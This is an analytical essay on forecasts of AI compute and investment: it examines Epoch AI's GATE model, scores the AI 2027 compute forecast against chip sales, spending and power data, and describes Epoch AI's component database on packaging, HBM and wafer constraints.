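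Over the long run, and far from the limit, efficiency grows λ/φ times as fast as research spending. The paper's values give a ratio of 1.8 for hardware and 0.44 for software, while Epoch AI's online documentation lists 5.2 and 1.25. The gap seems to arise because the paper derives φ from a λ of 0.4 and then lowers λ to 0.14 without changing φ. The software ratio is therefore below 1 in the paper but above 1 in the documentation. According to the documentation, progress slows when the ratio is below 1, even as investment rises, and can accelerate without bound when it is above 1, until efficiency nears the limit. The documentation also allows a software limit of up to 10^12, compared with 10^8 in the paper, although both use a default of 10^4.

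### The price of growing quickly

In GATE, compute gets more expensive the faster the world adds it. What the economy actually pays each year, I, is:

spending: I = Q ÷ (χ·a·H) × [(1 + a·q·H/Q)^χ − 1]

The exponent χ sets how steeply costs rise, and the adjustment timescale, a, sets how soon they start to matter. The defaults are 4 and 2 years. If x is the year's gross additions as a share of the stock (q·H/Q), the average cost of new compute, relative to its price without adjustment costs, becomes:

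cost multiple: I/q = [(1 + 2x)^4 − 1] ÷ 8x

When additions are 50 percent (x = 0.5), 1 + 2x is 2, and the average unit costs (2^4 − 1)/4 = 3.75 times the basic price. The last unit costs more than the average, at (1 + 2x)^3 = 8 times the basic price.

| Gross additions per year, as a share of the stock | Average cost multiple | Multiple for the last unit |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 30% | 2.3 | 4.1 |
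| 50% | 3.75 | 8 |
| 100% | 10 | 27 |
| 200% | 39 | 125 |

Replacements count as additions, so even a world that only keeps its stock constant pays 2.3 times the basic price.

Erdil and colleagues illustrate the formula with gentler values, an exponent of 2 and a timescale of 1 year. They write that an economy investing the equivalent of its whole stock in a year would lose about 70 percent of the money to adjustment costs. But under their formula, it would lose about 27 percent, and the other 73 percent would become new capital.

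The real industry has grown much faster than the default formula makes affordable. The world's stock of compute tripled in 2025, which is a continuous growth rate of about 110 percent, and at that rate the formula multiplies the cost by 12. (The solver works in yearly steps, and measuring the year's additions against the opening stock gives a rate of 200 percent and a multiple of 39.) GATE's basic price is that of an Nvidia H100, about $30,000. At 12 times that price, each H100-equivalent added in 2025 would have cost over $350,000, and the year's 10 million would have cost about $3.5 trillion. According to Epoch AI, AI capital spending was still only approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026. Even if buyers had spent a full $1 trillion on the chips of 2025, including buildings and power, each H100-equivalent would have cost $100,000, about three times the basic price.

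The default costs may be too steep. Epoch AI's plausible ranges go down to an exponent of 3 and a timescale of 1 year, and together these values give a multiple of 2.5 for 2025, which fits the spending. The basic price could also be wrong. It is based on what an H100 cost when the industry was already expanding very fast, so it may include a shortage premium that the formula then adds again.

The trend in prices cannot be used to estimate the slope if the stock grows at a steady rate. The multiple then stays constant, and compute gets cheaper as chips improve, whether the multiple is 2 or 12. An estimate would require prices from a time when growth changed. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* records a surge in chip sales in 2023 and slower growth since, so prices from that period might make an estimate possible.

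The model's starting values partly hide the problem. If the world had 5 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2025, that stock was worth $150 billion at the basic price. The $200 billion that Erdil and colleagues assume for yearly spending would have added only 42 percent to it at the default costs, or 12 percent after depreciation. But their default for the compute available to run AI is about a fifteenth of that stock, because they divided published estimates by ten to exclude compute that AI could not use. If the smaller figure is taken as the whole stock, the same $200 billion roughly doubles it in a year, which is closer to the growth that occurred.

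### From compute to output

GATE divides effective compute between training, which produces models that can do more kinds of task, and running those models, which supplies labour. At the start, AI can do 10 percent of all tasks. It could do every task after a training run of 10^36.5 effective operations, compared with 5 × 10^25 for the largest run at the start of 2025. By default, automation begins to spread at about 10^30.6 operations, and each further tenfold increase adds roughly 15 percentage points to the share of tasks AI can do. Running a model for longer can also substitute for an increase in training compute of up to about 300 times.

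The figure for full automation is based on comparisons with the human brain and with evolution, and its plausible range is 10^33 to 10^41. Epoch AI says this figure is among the parameters that most affect the results.

On each automated task, the number of AI workers is the compute assigned to it divided by the compute needed to match one person. Human and AI labour then combine with other capital:

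output: Y = A · W^0.65 · K^0.35

Here K is all capital other than compute, A is a constant for general productivity, and W is effective labour across all tasks. The tasks complement one another, so a shortage of labour on one limits what the others can contribute. Economists call this a Baumol effect, and in GATE it is fairly mild. If AI labour became unlimited on 30 percent of tasks and the people who used to do them moved to the rest, effective labour would rise about 2.5-fold, and output would rise by 80 percent even with no extra capital.

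In GATE, a "social planner", an imaginary decision-maker who controls the whole economy, divides the world's output each year between consumption, ordinary capital, compute, hardware research and software research. The planner aims to maximise the welfare of a typical household over its entire future, discounting later consumption by 5 percent a year.

### What the model predicts

In the post launching *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI reported that investment in compute could exceed 10 percent of world output, about 50 times the level at the time. The economy would grow at 2 to 20 times its usual 3 percent a year while automation spread. Most of the investment would come before AI earned much, because the model's planner anticipates the eventual gains.

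Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, gave more detail three months later. In the default run, the best level of AI investment for 2025 was $25 trillion. The world economy grew by 23 percent in 2027, a figure they considered extremely unlikely to come true. They then switched on three optional additions meant to make the model more cautious:

- **R&D spillovers.** Companies capture only part of the value of their research, so they do less of it.
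- **Investor uncertainty.** The planner sees a 50 percent chance that AI will never automate more than 30 percent of tasks.
- **Labour frictions.** People whose tasks AI takes over never move to other tasks.

| Run | AI investment at the start | Economic growth |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 24% of world output | Can exceed 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks |
| With R&D spillovers | Almost unchanged | – |
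| With R&D spillovers and uncertainty | About 15% of world output | – |
| With all three additions | – | 12% a year once AI can do 40% of tasks, above 30% near full automation |

The growth results are more robust to the additions than the investment results. Growth slows a great deal but stays far above any past rate for the world economy. But even the cautious run assumes that AI eventually does every task, and Epoch AI concedes that many tasks would also need robots or other equipment, which the model leaves out.

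GATE's default run predicts about 25 times as much investment as companies actually make, and the run with spillovers and uncertainty still predicts about 16 times as much. Potlogea and Ho suggest several possible reasons, including expected regulation, taxes on unusually high profits, the cost of automating physical work and conformism among investors, but they could not identify the main one. They still take the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, though this evidence is weak because investment is where the model fits reality worst.

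One difference is that GATE's planner can spend any part of the world's output on compute without needing a lender's approval.

The steep adjustment costs also make the headline figure of $25 trillion hard to interpret. If the planner spent it all on compute, starting from the 5 million H100-equivalents that existed at the start of 2025, the money would buy about 13 million more under the default formula. Those would be worth less than $400 billion at the basic price. The real industry added about 10 million that year for a small fraction of $25 trillion. Lower adjustment costs would make the same expansion far cheaper but would also encourage the planner to expand further, so their effect on total investment is not obvious.

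The paper and Epoch AI's documentation describe the spillover addition differently. In the paper's solution method, the planner fixes a plan after underestimating what research will achieve, and research then proves more productive than expected. According to the documentation, the adjustment also lowers the actual benefits of research, which makes the run more pessimistic.

### Why the planner never overbuilds

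GATE's default version cannot produce a bust, which requires somebody to build capacity and later regret it, as manufacturers do in models of the chip cycle. A single planner makes every investment decision and knows in advance how much compute each further step of automation will take. There are no companies competing for market share and no lenders who might panic. Investment can still fall, for example when spending on training drops to zero after full automation, but the planner foresees the fall and prepares for it.

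GATE removes another cause of busts by having money spent on compute add to the stock without a fixed delay. Erdil and colleagues cite a sample of 635 chip factories, which took between 1.6 and 2.2 years from the start of construction to production, depending on the region. But they used these figures to set the adjustment timescale of 2 years, which makes fast growth expensive without delaying the new compute. If more compute stops being worthwhile, the planner can stop adding it in the same year, with no half-built factories still to open.

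The adjustment-cost formula also does not capture sudden losses of supply. Costs depend on additions relative to the compute stock, so the formula uses installed chips as a proxy for the industry's capacity to make new ones. An earthquake that destroyed TSMC's factories would therefore change nothing in the formula, while a fire that destroyed a data centre would make new chips more expensive even if every chip factory was intact. A user could simulate a supply loss by raising the cost parameters, but would have to decide its size and duration in advance.

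For the same reason, the formula makes growth look too expensive over a year or more with its default values, and too easy over a few months. The short-term error arises because the planner can always get more chips by paying more, even when the factories are full.

In GATE, the adjustment cost is a real loss of resources, which nobody can then consume or reinvest. In a market, much of what buyers pay during a shortage is a transfer to sellers. High memory prices hurt a cloud company, but the money goes to suppliers such as SK Hynix or Micron, which may use it to expand. GATE cannot represent this transfer because it has no prices.

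### What uncertainty changes

The uncertainty addition replaces the planner's perfect foresight with a set of possible limits on automation, each with a probability. The paths for these limits are identical until AI reaches the lowest one. If automation continues past that limit, the planner rules it out and revises the plan.

Epoch AI gives an example in which investors put a 50 percent chance on AI being able to automate at most half of all tasks, 30 percent on a limit of 80 percent, and 20 percent on full automation. Once AI passes the halfway point, the first possibility is ruled out. In the paper, the planner scales up the remaining probabilities in proportion, to 60 and 40 percent, as the standard rules of probability require. In the documentation, the planner splits the lost 50 points equally, which gives 55 and 45 percent and makes investors a little too confident of full automation.

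Under either rule, the planner invests less at first because the investment may yield little. But the most optimistic path in the set always turns out to be true, so investors who fear that AI will stall grow more confident at every step. Nobody in the model expects full automation and then learns that AI has stopped at 80 percent of tasks, which is the kind of news that could cause a bust.

A modeller could change this by making one of the lower limits the true one. The planner would then cut investment when it reached that limit, and some earlier spending would look wasteful in hindsight. But the downturn would probably be milder than a real one, because the planner has no debts to repay and would already have allowed for the possibility.

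### Missing markets and missing limits

Golub points out that, apart from research spillovers, a planner's choices match those of a market if markets are sufficiently complete. Sufficiently complete markets let people trade and insure against every future outcome that matters to them. AI companies cannot do this. For example, nobody sells them reliable insurance against a fall in demand for AI in 2029, so they and their lenders carry that risk themselves.

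Golub recommended adding taxes, subsidies and other distortions to the planner's problem, and considered this the easiest improvement. Some distortions would raise investment. For example, companies in a winner-take-most market may overinvest early to secure a monopoly. The spillover addition can only discourage research, because its parameter starts at 2 and any value above 1 lowers the expected returns. Golub also doubts that AI companies do too little research from society's point of view, since they do not bear the full cost of the dangers they create.

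Golub was also concerned about the constant that sets how well tasks substitute for one another. AI that assists experts today might supervise or replace them later, and Golub thought many of the model's qualitative predictions might not hold if this relationship changed. The review was favourable overall and recommended publication.

Greenblatt, by contrast, thought GATE's projections were too slow. Even its fast scenario, built from 95th-percentile values, was much slower than what he considered most likely. After about three hours with the paper, he thought that GATE handled the step from AI revenue to new chip factories better than earlier models of this kind, but that its assumptions effectively left out AI that works much faster or better than people. Such AI might speed up factory construction, for instance, but GATE's adjustment-cost parameters stay fixed no matter how much of the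 economy AI has automated.

Erdil and colleagues acknowledge many of the model's gaps. The model holds general productivity constant, so AI cannot speed up science outside computing, which makes the growth results too low. It also leaves out training data, which may run short. It reduces all progress to effective compute, so it doesn't account for training steps that must happen one after another, however many chips are available. The paper cites research that puts the resulting limit at roughly 10^28 to 10^31 operations for a single training run. With the default settings, full automation needs a run of at least 10^30 actual operations, even after the maximum help from better software and longer running times, so it may lie beyond this limit.

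Some odd results may also come from the solver, which searches for the best plan numerically and can miss it. Epoch AI advises users to change the parameters slightly and check whether a surprising result remains. It considers the model's numbers much less reliable than its general patterns, and does not present them as its own forecasts.

The paper's proposals for future work include adding explicit limits on electricity and advanced chip manufacturing capacity to the model. Erdil and colleagues acknowledge that a smooth cost curve does not fully capture these limits, and that adding them could substantially change how much AI the world can deploy and when.

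## The AI 2027 compute forecast: counting chips forward from factory capacity

The compute forecast for *AI 2027* starts from how many chips factories can make, a limit that GATE leaves out. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027* in April 2025 as a scenario in which AI goes from automating programming to superintelligence during 2027. That would take a great deal of compute, and Romeo Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025) estimated how much the industry could supply. Dean projected factory output year by year, then worked out what the chips would cost and how much electricity they would need.

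### Two growth factors

The core of the forecast is one multiplication:

growth in compute made per year = growth in chip efficiency × growth in chip production = 1.35 × 1.65 ≈ 2.2

Dean rounds the result to 2.25. Efficiency here means processing performance per unit of chip area. Nvidia's B200 has 2.5 times the performance of an H100 but twice the area, so it is 1.25 times as efficient. Dean expected its successor, Rubin, to have six times the performance of an H100 and 2.4 times the area. That would make Rubin 2.5 times as efficient as the H100 after three years, an improvement of about 1.35 times per year.

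Production is the number of H100-sized chips that leave the factories. Dean expected packaging and HBM to limit it, and capacity for both to double every year. He divided that growth factor of two by 1.2 because newer chips are harder to make. Memory makers, for example, were moving from stacks of eight layers to stacks of 12 and 16, and harder products fail testing more often. He therefore expected production to grow by a factor of about 1.65 each year.

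The suppliers had announced slower growth. TSMC planned to expand packaging capacity 1.6-fold a year through 2026, and SK Hynix projected the same growth in demand for HBM. Dean thought they would beat these figures because packaging and HBM capacity had each grown about 2.5-fold in 2024. But his allowance for difficulty brings the rate back close to 1.6, so the forecast roughly extends the suppliers' figures to 2027.

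| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency of the average new chip (H100 = 1) | 0.66 | 0.9 | 1.22 | 1.64 | 2.4 |
| H100-sized chips made | 3M | 5.5M | 9M | 16M | 25M |
| H100-equivalents made | 2M | 5M | 11M | 25M | 60M |
| Stock at year's end, in H100-equivalents | 4M | 8.5M | 18M | 40M | 100M |
| Hardware cost per H100-equivalent | $50,000 | $40,000 | $25,000 | $20,000 | $15,000 |
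| Spending on AI data centres | $110B | $270B | $400B | $600B | $1T |
| Power needed by AI data centres | 5 GW | 9 GW | 15 GW | 29 GW | 62 GW |

The third row is the product of the first two. The stock is roughly the running total of production plus 2 million H100-equivalents from before 2023, less some retirements. Dean assumes chips last about four years. Efficiency rises a little above its trend in 2027 because Dean expects AI to help design specialised chips by then. This is the only place in the forecast where better AI increases the supply of compute.

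The forecast of 100 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027 depends mostly on a single year's deliveries, because 60 million of them are made in 2027.

### When wafers would run short

Dean thought the supply of logic wafers was very unlikely to limit AI chip production before 2028. He estimated that TSMC made about 2.5 million wafers in 2023 with N5 and N3, its most advanced processes in production at the time. Each wafer could yield about 28 working H100-sized chips, or 70 million in all, and AI used only about 3 percent of that capacity. The 25 million chips forecast for 2027 would need 36 percent of 2023 capacity. If TSMC expanded by 15 percent a year, as Dean expected, they would need only about 20 percent of 2027 capacity.

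After 2027, he expected limited wafer supply to slow growth in chip production from 1.65-fold to about 1.25-fold a year. He does not show how he derived the lower figure. If wafer capacity grows 1.15-fold a year, AI's share of the wafers would still have to rise by about 9 percent a year (1.25 ÷ 1.15 = 1.09), leaving a smaller share for phones and computers. How soon the limit arrives depends largely on how much capacity phone and computer makers give up, which cannot be determined by counting wafers.

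If efficiency kept improving at the old rate, the compute made each year would grow 1.7-fold instead of 2.2-fold. Ignoring retirements, the stock would reach about 370 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2029 instead of 530 million.

Plans for new factories fit Dean's figure of 15 percent. SEMI (2025) forecast in June 2025 that the world's capacity for advanced chips would grow from 850,000 wafers a month in 2024 to 1.16 million in 2026 and 1.4 million in 2028, about 14 percent a year. Growth would slow to about 10 percent a year from 2026 to 2028. SEMI's category is broader than Dean's because it includes older processes and other manufacturers. Its figures are also based on plans that chipmakers may since have raised.

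The claim about wafers was right for 2025. Epoch AI found that packaging and HBM limited output that year. The claim looks less safe for 2026 because TSMC is short of its newest chips. Dean's method also combines two generations of chip technology. Nvidia's chips move from N5 to N3 with Rubin, so N3 can run short while N5 lines have spare capacity. AI companies may still get their wafers by outbidding phone makers, in which case the shortage would raise prices before it reduced the number of AI chips.

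### The score on chips and the stock

Epoch AI's table of chip sales provides a check on the forecast's quantities. Both sources use nearly the same unit, but Dean leaves out chips with less than about a quarter of an H100's performance. Epoch AI's sales for 2024 total 5.3 million H100-equivalents, or about 4.7 million without the weaker chips, mainly Google's TPU v5e, Nvidia's H20 and Amazon's first Trainium. Dean's starting estimate of 5 million was close to this. The weaker chips had almost disappeared from sales by 2025, so the cut-off hardly matters after that.

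Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimated that chip sales through the end of 2025 totaled roughly 20 million H100-equivalents. About 7 million of those were sold before 2025, which leaves 13 to 14 million for the year, 20 to 30 percent more than the 11 million in the forecast.

Figures for all of 2026 do not exist yet, but the trend is fairly clear. In October 2026, Josh You reported in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the compute sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Google's chips contributed to this growth. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which supplies them, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, twice as many as in the second. At 2.5-fold growth, total sales in 2026 would be 33 to 35 million H100-equivalents.

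| | Forecast | Sales data | In operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents made in 2025 | 11M | 13–14M | – |
| Stock at the end of 2025 | 18M | About 20M | 12–16M |
| H100-equivalents made in 2026 | 25M | 33–35M (trend) | – |
| Stock at the end of 2026 | 40M | 53–55M (trend) | 33–43M (trend) |

Dean forecasts the stock of "globally available" compute, which could mean chips sold or chips in operation. His forecast was too low for chips sold, by about a tenth at the end of 2025 and roughly a quarter at the end of 2026. Epoch AI assumes that chips start operating one or two quarters after they are sold, which gives the 12 to 16 million in the table, and the last row applies the same delays to the trend. Compared with these estimates of chips in operation, Dean's forecast was somewhat too high in 2025 and may be almost exactly right in 2026.

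Two errors partly cancel in the sales comparison. Dean's estimate of the stock at the end of 2024 was higher than Epoch AI's total of about 7 million, partly because he included more old chips. But he expected the stock to roughly double in 2025, while Epoch AI's figure almost tripled.

He seems to have gone wrong when he divided his initial estimate, a doubling of chip production, by 1.2 to allow for difficulty. If efficiency improved 1.35-fold a year, as he assumed, sales growth of 2.5 to 2.7 times means that chip production grew 1.85 to 2 times, which is about what he first estimated. But the sales data do not separate efficiency from production, so faster efficiency gains could explain some of the difference.

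Growth rates for compute also vary with the period and the quantity measured. An earlier Epoch AI fit to the compute sold each quarter gave 3.3-fold growth a year since 2022, with a 90 percent interval of 2.7 to 4.1. It included the surge of 2023, which the newer figure of 2.5 leaves out. After such a surge, the total stock of compute grows faster than sales for a while, because it is still small compared with the latest deliveries. Even without any disruption, if sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in the stock falls from about 2.9-fold in 2025 to 2.7-fold in 2026 and 2.6-fold in 2027. Jason Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (November 2026) put the latest yearly growth in compute capacity at 2.6-fold, close to these projections.

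On the same path, total sales pass 100 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2027, a little before Dean's date. They would still reach that level by the end of the year if deliveries in 2027 were only about 1.35 times those of 2026. The forecast for 2027 could therefore come true even if growth in deliveries slowed sharply.

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) reached a similar verdict, finding compute growth "mostly on pace" with the possible exception of the largest training run. Its best guess was that no company had trained a model with substantially more compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. Dean had projected a run of 4 × 10^27 operations between July 2025 and February 2026, four times the size of the previous one. An outside assessment, *AI 2027 Tracker*, concluded in April 2026 that increases in compute had mostly fallen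 behind schedule. The two assessments are compatible if the second refers mainly to training runs.

A lack of chips was probably not the reason for the missing run. Dean expected the leading AI company to use an average of 1 million H100-equivalents in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI went from about 400,000 at the start of that year to 1.7 million at the end, an average of about the same. Forecasters can therefore be right about chip production but wrong about what companies do with the chips.

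### The score on spending and power

Dean was further off on money. He forecast $600 billion of spending in 2026, and in May Epoch AI expected AI capital spending to approach a rate of $1 trillion a year in 2026. A higher total can mean more chips or dearer ones, so it helps to split it:

| 2026 | H100-equivalents | Cost of each, including buildings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 25M | $24,000 | $600B |
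| Trend, if spending reaches $1 trillion | 34M | $29,000 | $1T |
| Trend, if spending reaches $850 billion | 34M | $25,000 | $850B |

If spending is $1 trillion, quantity was 36 percent above the forecast and cost per unit was about 20 percent above it. If spending is $850 billion, nearly all of the error is in quantity. The split is rough because some of the money spent in 2026 pays for buildings and chips that will start operating in 2027.

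Dean also appears to have misjudged prices. He expected the hardware cost of an H100-equivalent to fall by a fifth in 2026, but according to Epoch AI, the hourly price of renting an AI chip had risen by about 30 percent by May. Rents can rise faster than purchase prices in a shortage, but they probably would not have risen this much if compute had become as cheap as Dean expected. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. Dean's figures for the leading AI company that year were $30 billion in one table and $40 billion in another.

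Dean's price forecast for 2025 was more accurate. Dividing the total chip cost in Epoch AI's table by the number of H100-equivalents gives about $20,000 each in 2024 and $14,000 in the first three quarters of 2025, a fall of about 30 percent. Dean expected 37 percent. His prices are about twice as high because they include servers and networking, so only the rates of decline can be compared. Epoch AI also uses one price per type of chip, so its average falls when buyers switch to newer models but doesn't rise when a seller charges more for the same model during a shortage.

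Hyperscalers' capital spending is an even less direct measure. It grew by about 70 percent in 2025, and companies announced similar growth for 2026, whereas Dean expected world spending on AI data centres to grow by about 50 percent in each year. But the companies' totals include spending unrelated to AI. Dean estimated that the share spent on AI servers in 2024 ranged from 33 percent at Amazon to 55 percent at Microsoft. The totals also exclude other buyers. The five largest hyperscalers owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

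The spending row also has an internal problem. After hardware costs, it leaves about $100 billion for buildings, cooling and power equipment in each of 2026 and 2027. But the forecast adds 14 gigawatts in 2026 and 33 in 2027, so the money per gigawatt falls from about $7 billion to $3 billion. If it stayed at $7 billion, spending in 2027 would exceed $1.1 trillion, even if the forecast's chip prices are right.

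Dean's forecast of 15 gigawatts of electricity for 2025 was about a third too low, though this is the easiest item to score wrongly. The chips sold by September 2025 have a combined rated power of about 11 gigawatts. According to Epoch AI, a whole data centre typically draws about twice as much as its chips, because servers, networks and cooling also need power, which brings the total to about 22 gigawatts. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported a power requirement of over 10 gigawatts, which makes the forecast look too high, but that figure matches the rated power of the chips alone.

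The cause is his allowance for this overhead. He assumed 1,000 watts per H100, which is rated at 700 watts, so his factor was 1.4 instead of 2. Applying 1.4 to the chips sold gives 15 to 16 gigawatts, almost exactly his forecast. If the same error carries through to 2027, the 62 gigawatts he expected would be closer to 90, and a shortage of power could delay the use of chips sooner than one would expect from his figures.

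### How other forecasts turned out

Most published forecasts from 2023 and 2024 missed by more. Ben Bajarin (2026) reviewed a collection of them for the market research firm Creative Strategies in *In 2023-2024 We Weren't Bullish Enough*. He points out that a newer forecast shows only that expectations have changed, and that it takes an actual outcome to prove an old forecast wrong.

| Made in | Forecast | Later figure | Type of later figure |
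|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | Memory sales of about $130B in 2024 | $165B | Outcome |
| January 2024 | Total chip sales of $645B in 2024 | $631B | Outcome |
| January 2024 | Total chip sales of $718B in 2025 | $796B | Outcome |
| August 2023 | Capacity for 25,000–30,000 CoWoS wafers a month in 2025 | Over 80,000 | Estimate from January 2025 |
| 2024 | Memory sales of $214B in 2026 | $550–570B | Newer forecast |
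| May 2024 | Data-centre capital spending of $500B worldwide in 2027 | $1.18T for seven companies | Newer forecast |

Forecasts of total chip sales came within about 11 percent of the outcome. The large misses were in the parts of the market closest to AI, and most of these are revisions to forecasts that could still prove wrong. Some comparisons also mix categories. Bajarin notes that Nvidia's data-centre business took in $75 billion in one quarter, 60 percent of what a 2023 forecast expected from all AI processors in 2027, but he points out that Nvidia's figure includes networking equipment and complete systems.

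Price was a large part of the problem here too. Creative Strategies had modelled the number of chips from factory capacity but, Bajarin writes, did not fully appreciate how much suppliers could charge in a shortage. The firm now expects the number of chips sold worldwide to grow by only 25 to 30 percent between 2025 and 2028, while the average price nearly triples. If that happens, chip revenue will greatly overstate the growth in the number of chips.

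The forecast of CoWoS packaging also counted capacity and was too low by a factor of about three, which is a warning about Dean's method. It gave a low probability that packaging would remain a bottleneck after 2024, but TSMC still described packaging as tight in July 2026. Capacity responds to demand within a couple of years, especially for equipment that is quicker to install than a new fab. A count of existing plans is therefore most reliable over the period when it is too late to change them. Dean had two more years of data and a shorter horizon than the CoWoS forecast, both of which were advantages.

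Bajarin's collection also dates from the middle of a boom, when nearly every old forecast will seem too low. It does include some forecasts that were too high. In one survey, technology executives expected almost every company to have AI in production by the end of 2024, but the share in later surveys was 30 percent for that year and 39 percent for 2025.

### Money follows the chips

In Dean's model, factories determine how many chips exist, and the number of chips and their cost determine how much the world spends on them. The calculation doesn't account for whether anybody can or wants to pay that much. Dean does project revenue for the leading AI company, from $45 billion in 2026 to $140 billion in 2027, but projected chip production would be the same if revenue were half as large.

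A spending limit would slow growth even if every factory and packaging line worked perfectly. In the forecast, $1 trillion buys 60 million H100-equivalents in 2027, or about $16,700 each with buildings included. If companies and lenders were willing to spend only $600 billion, the amount forecast for 2026, they could buy 36 million at that price. The stock would then reach 76 million instead of 100 million, growing 1.9-fold that year instead of 2.5-fold. Chipmakers with spare capacity would offer discounts, which would reduce the shortfall.

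The AI 2027 compute forecast also leaves out orders, so buyers cannot cancel them. Every packaging line runs at full capacity from the day it opens, which rules out the half-empty factories seen in the chip-cycle models. GATE has the investment rule that the forecast lacks, but it doesn't include factories running at full capacity. A model that combined the two would still leave out lenders.

Factory capacity is an upper limit on deliveries. It works as a forecast only while buyers want everything the factories can make, and so far they have. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, found that demand for tokens, the pieces of text that AI models read and write, appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to process them. This helps explain why Dean's quantities held up well, but it does not test his assumption about money, because a model without a budget limit produces the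 same forecast whether buyers can afford the chips easily or only just. By May 2026, capital spending already took up most of the hyperscalers' operating profits, so they can pay for less of the next increase from their own cash.

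## Epoch AI's component model: which part limits chip output

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) presents a database that estimates how much of the world's advanced wafers, packaging and HBM went into Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon chips in each quarter of 2024 and 2025. The database is meant to help find the binding constraint, the input whose shortage limits total output. Epoch AI used these estimates to find that packaging and HBM limited chip output in 2025.

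### From chips sold to components used

Chip designers do not publish how many wafers or memory stacks they use. Epoch AI works the numbers out in three steps:

1. It estimates how many chips of each type the four designers made in a quarter, starting from its data on chip sales.
2. It multiplies each number by what that type of chip needs, with an allowance for parts that fail.
3. It divides the total by the world's supply of the component in the same quarter.

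The formulas for the second step are:

logic wafers = chips ÷ (chips per wafer × share that work × share that survive packaging)

packaging wafers = chips ÷ (packages per wafer × share that survive packaging)

HBM in dollars = chips × gigabytes per chip × price per gigabyte ÷ share that survive packaging

The share of chips that survive packaging appears in all three because a failed package also ruins the working processor and memory inside it. Suppose a logic wafer has room for 30 chips, 70 percent of them work, and 95 percent of those survive packaging. Each wafer then yields about 20 finished chips, so making a million chips takes about 50,000 wafers.

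Supply is harder to estimate, and Epoch AI uses a different method for each component. For logic wafers, it divides TSMC's revenue from its N3 and N5 processes by an estimated price of $17,500 to $20,000 per wafer, then adds about a tenth for other manufacturers. For packaging, it uses analysts' figures for year-end CoWoS capacity, which rose from 35,000–40,000 wafers a month in 2024 to 65,000–75,000 in 2025, and assumes steady growth in between. For HBM, it uses worldwide sales, which Micron put at $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025.

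### Manufacturing lags and unsold chips

Chipmakers use components weeks before they record a sale. Epoch AI assumes a lag of ten weeks for logic wafers and eight weeks for memory and packaging capacity. So if designers sell 900,000 chips in the second quarter, the model counts the memory and packaging for 600,000 of them in the first quarter.

Sales data also leave out unsold chips. Nvidia held $21.4 billion of inventory in January 2026, and Epoch AI attributes 70 to 80 percent of it to AI chips. Epoch AI calculates the number of finished chips by dividing their total value by the cost of making one. It assumes that about 70 percent of half-finished chips have reached packaging and already contain memory.

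Export controls make this correction important. Nvidia wrote off 600,000 to 700,000 H20 chips after the United States restricted their sale to China in April 2025, and it held about 700,000 unsold H200s at the end of that year. All of these chips had used wafers, memory and packaging. Google and Amazon have their chips made through outside partners, so their accounts show no comparable stock, and Epoch AI probably underestimates how much of these components they used.

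Nearly every input to the model is an estimate, including chip prices, failure rates and the contents of Nvidia's inventory. Epoch AI gives each input a range, draws values from the ranges many times and reports the middle result. Annual figures are more reliable than quarterly ones, because an error in the lag only moves components into a neighbouring quarter. The results are close to other estimates. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia used 187,000 CoWoS wafers in 2024, while the bank JP Morgan estimated 192,000. The gap is wider for Google's chips in 2025, where Epoch AI's figure is 81,000 and JP Morgan's is 96,000, but JP Morgan's may include chips for other companies.

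### What AI chips used in 2025

Epoch AI's headline estimate is that the four designers consumed over 90 percent of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM supply in 2025, but only about 12 percent of its advanced logic wafers. The database's documentation gives slightly lower shares: 87 percent of CoWoS, 90 percent of HBM and 10 percent of advanced logic wafers. Most of the difference for CoWoS and logic wafers comes from timing, because the headline estimate compares the chips with supply from an earlier period, when factories were smaller. For example, it puts CoWoS supply at about 600,000 wafers, while the documentation's figures imply about 640,000 for the calendar year.

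The quarterly figures show packaging loosening while memory tightened:

| Quarter | Share of CoWoS capacity used | Share of HBM sales used |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 98% | 64% |
| Q1 2025 | 99% | 85% |
| Q3 2025 | 86% | 92% |
| Q4 2025 | 84% | 97% |

Epoch AI estimates that the share of component spending that went to high-bandwidth memory (HBM) also rose, from 52 percent in the first quarter of 2024 to 63 percent in the last quarter of 2025.

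| Component | Share of cost, Q1 2024 | Share of cost, Q4 2025 | Spending in 2024 | Spending in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | 52% | 63% | $12.1B | $31.5B |
| Packaging | 19% | 15% | $4.0B | $8.3B |
| Logic | 14% | 13% | $3.1B | $7.0B |
| Other parts | 15% | 10% | $2.8B | $5.3B |

If only the cost of HBM is uncertain, its share is between 48 and 56 percent at the start and between 60 and 67 percent at the end. The ranges overlap only if HBM costs are at one extreme and the costs of every other component are at the opposite one, which is unlikely. Much of the increase comes from chip designs with more HBM. Nvidia's H100 has 80 gigabytes, the H200 has 141 and the B300 has 288.

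### Why the scarcest component sets output

Every chip needs all three components, so:

output = the smallest of (chips that the logic wafers allow, chips that packaging allows, chips that HBM allows)

Take a month with these invented supplies:

| Component | Monthly supply | One unit is enough for | Chips it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 4,000 wafers | 30 chips | 120,000 |
| Packaging | 6,000 wafers | 15 chips | 90,000 |
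| HBM | 100,000 sets | 1 chip | 100,000 |

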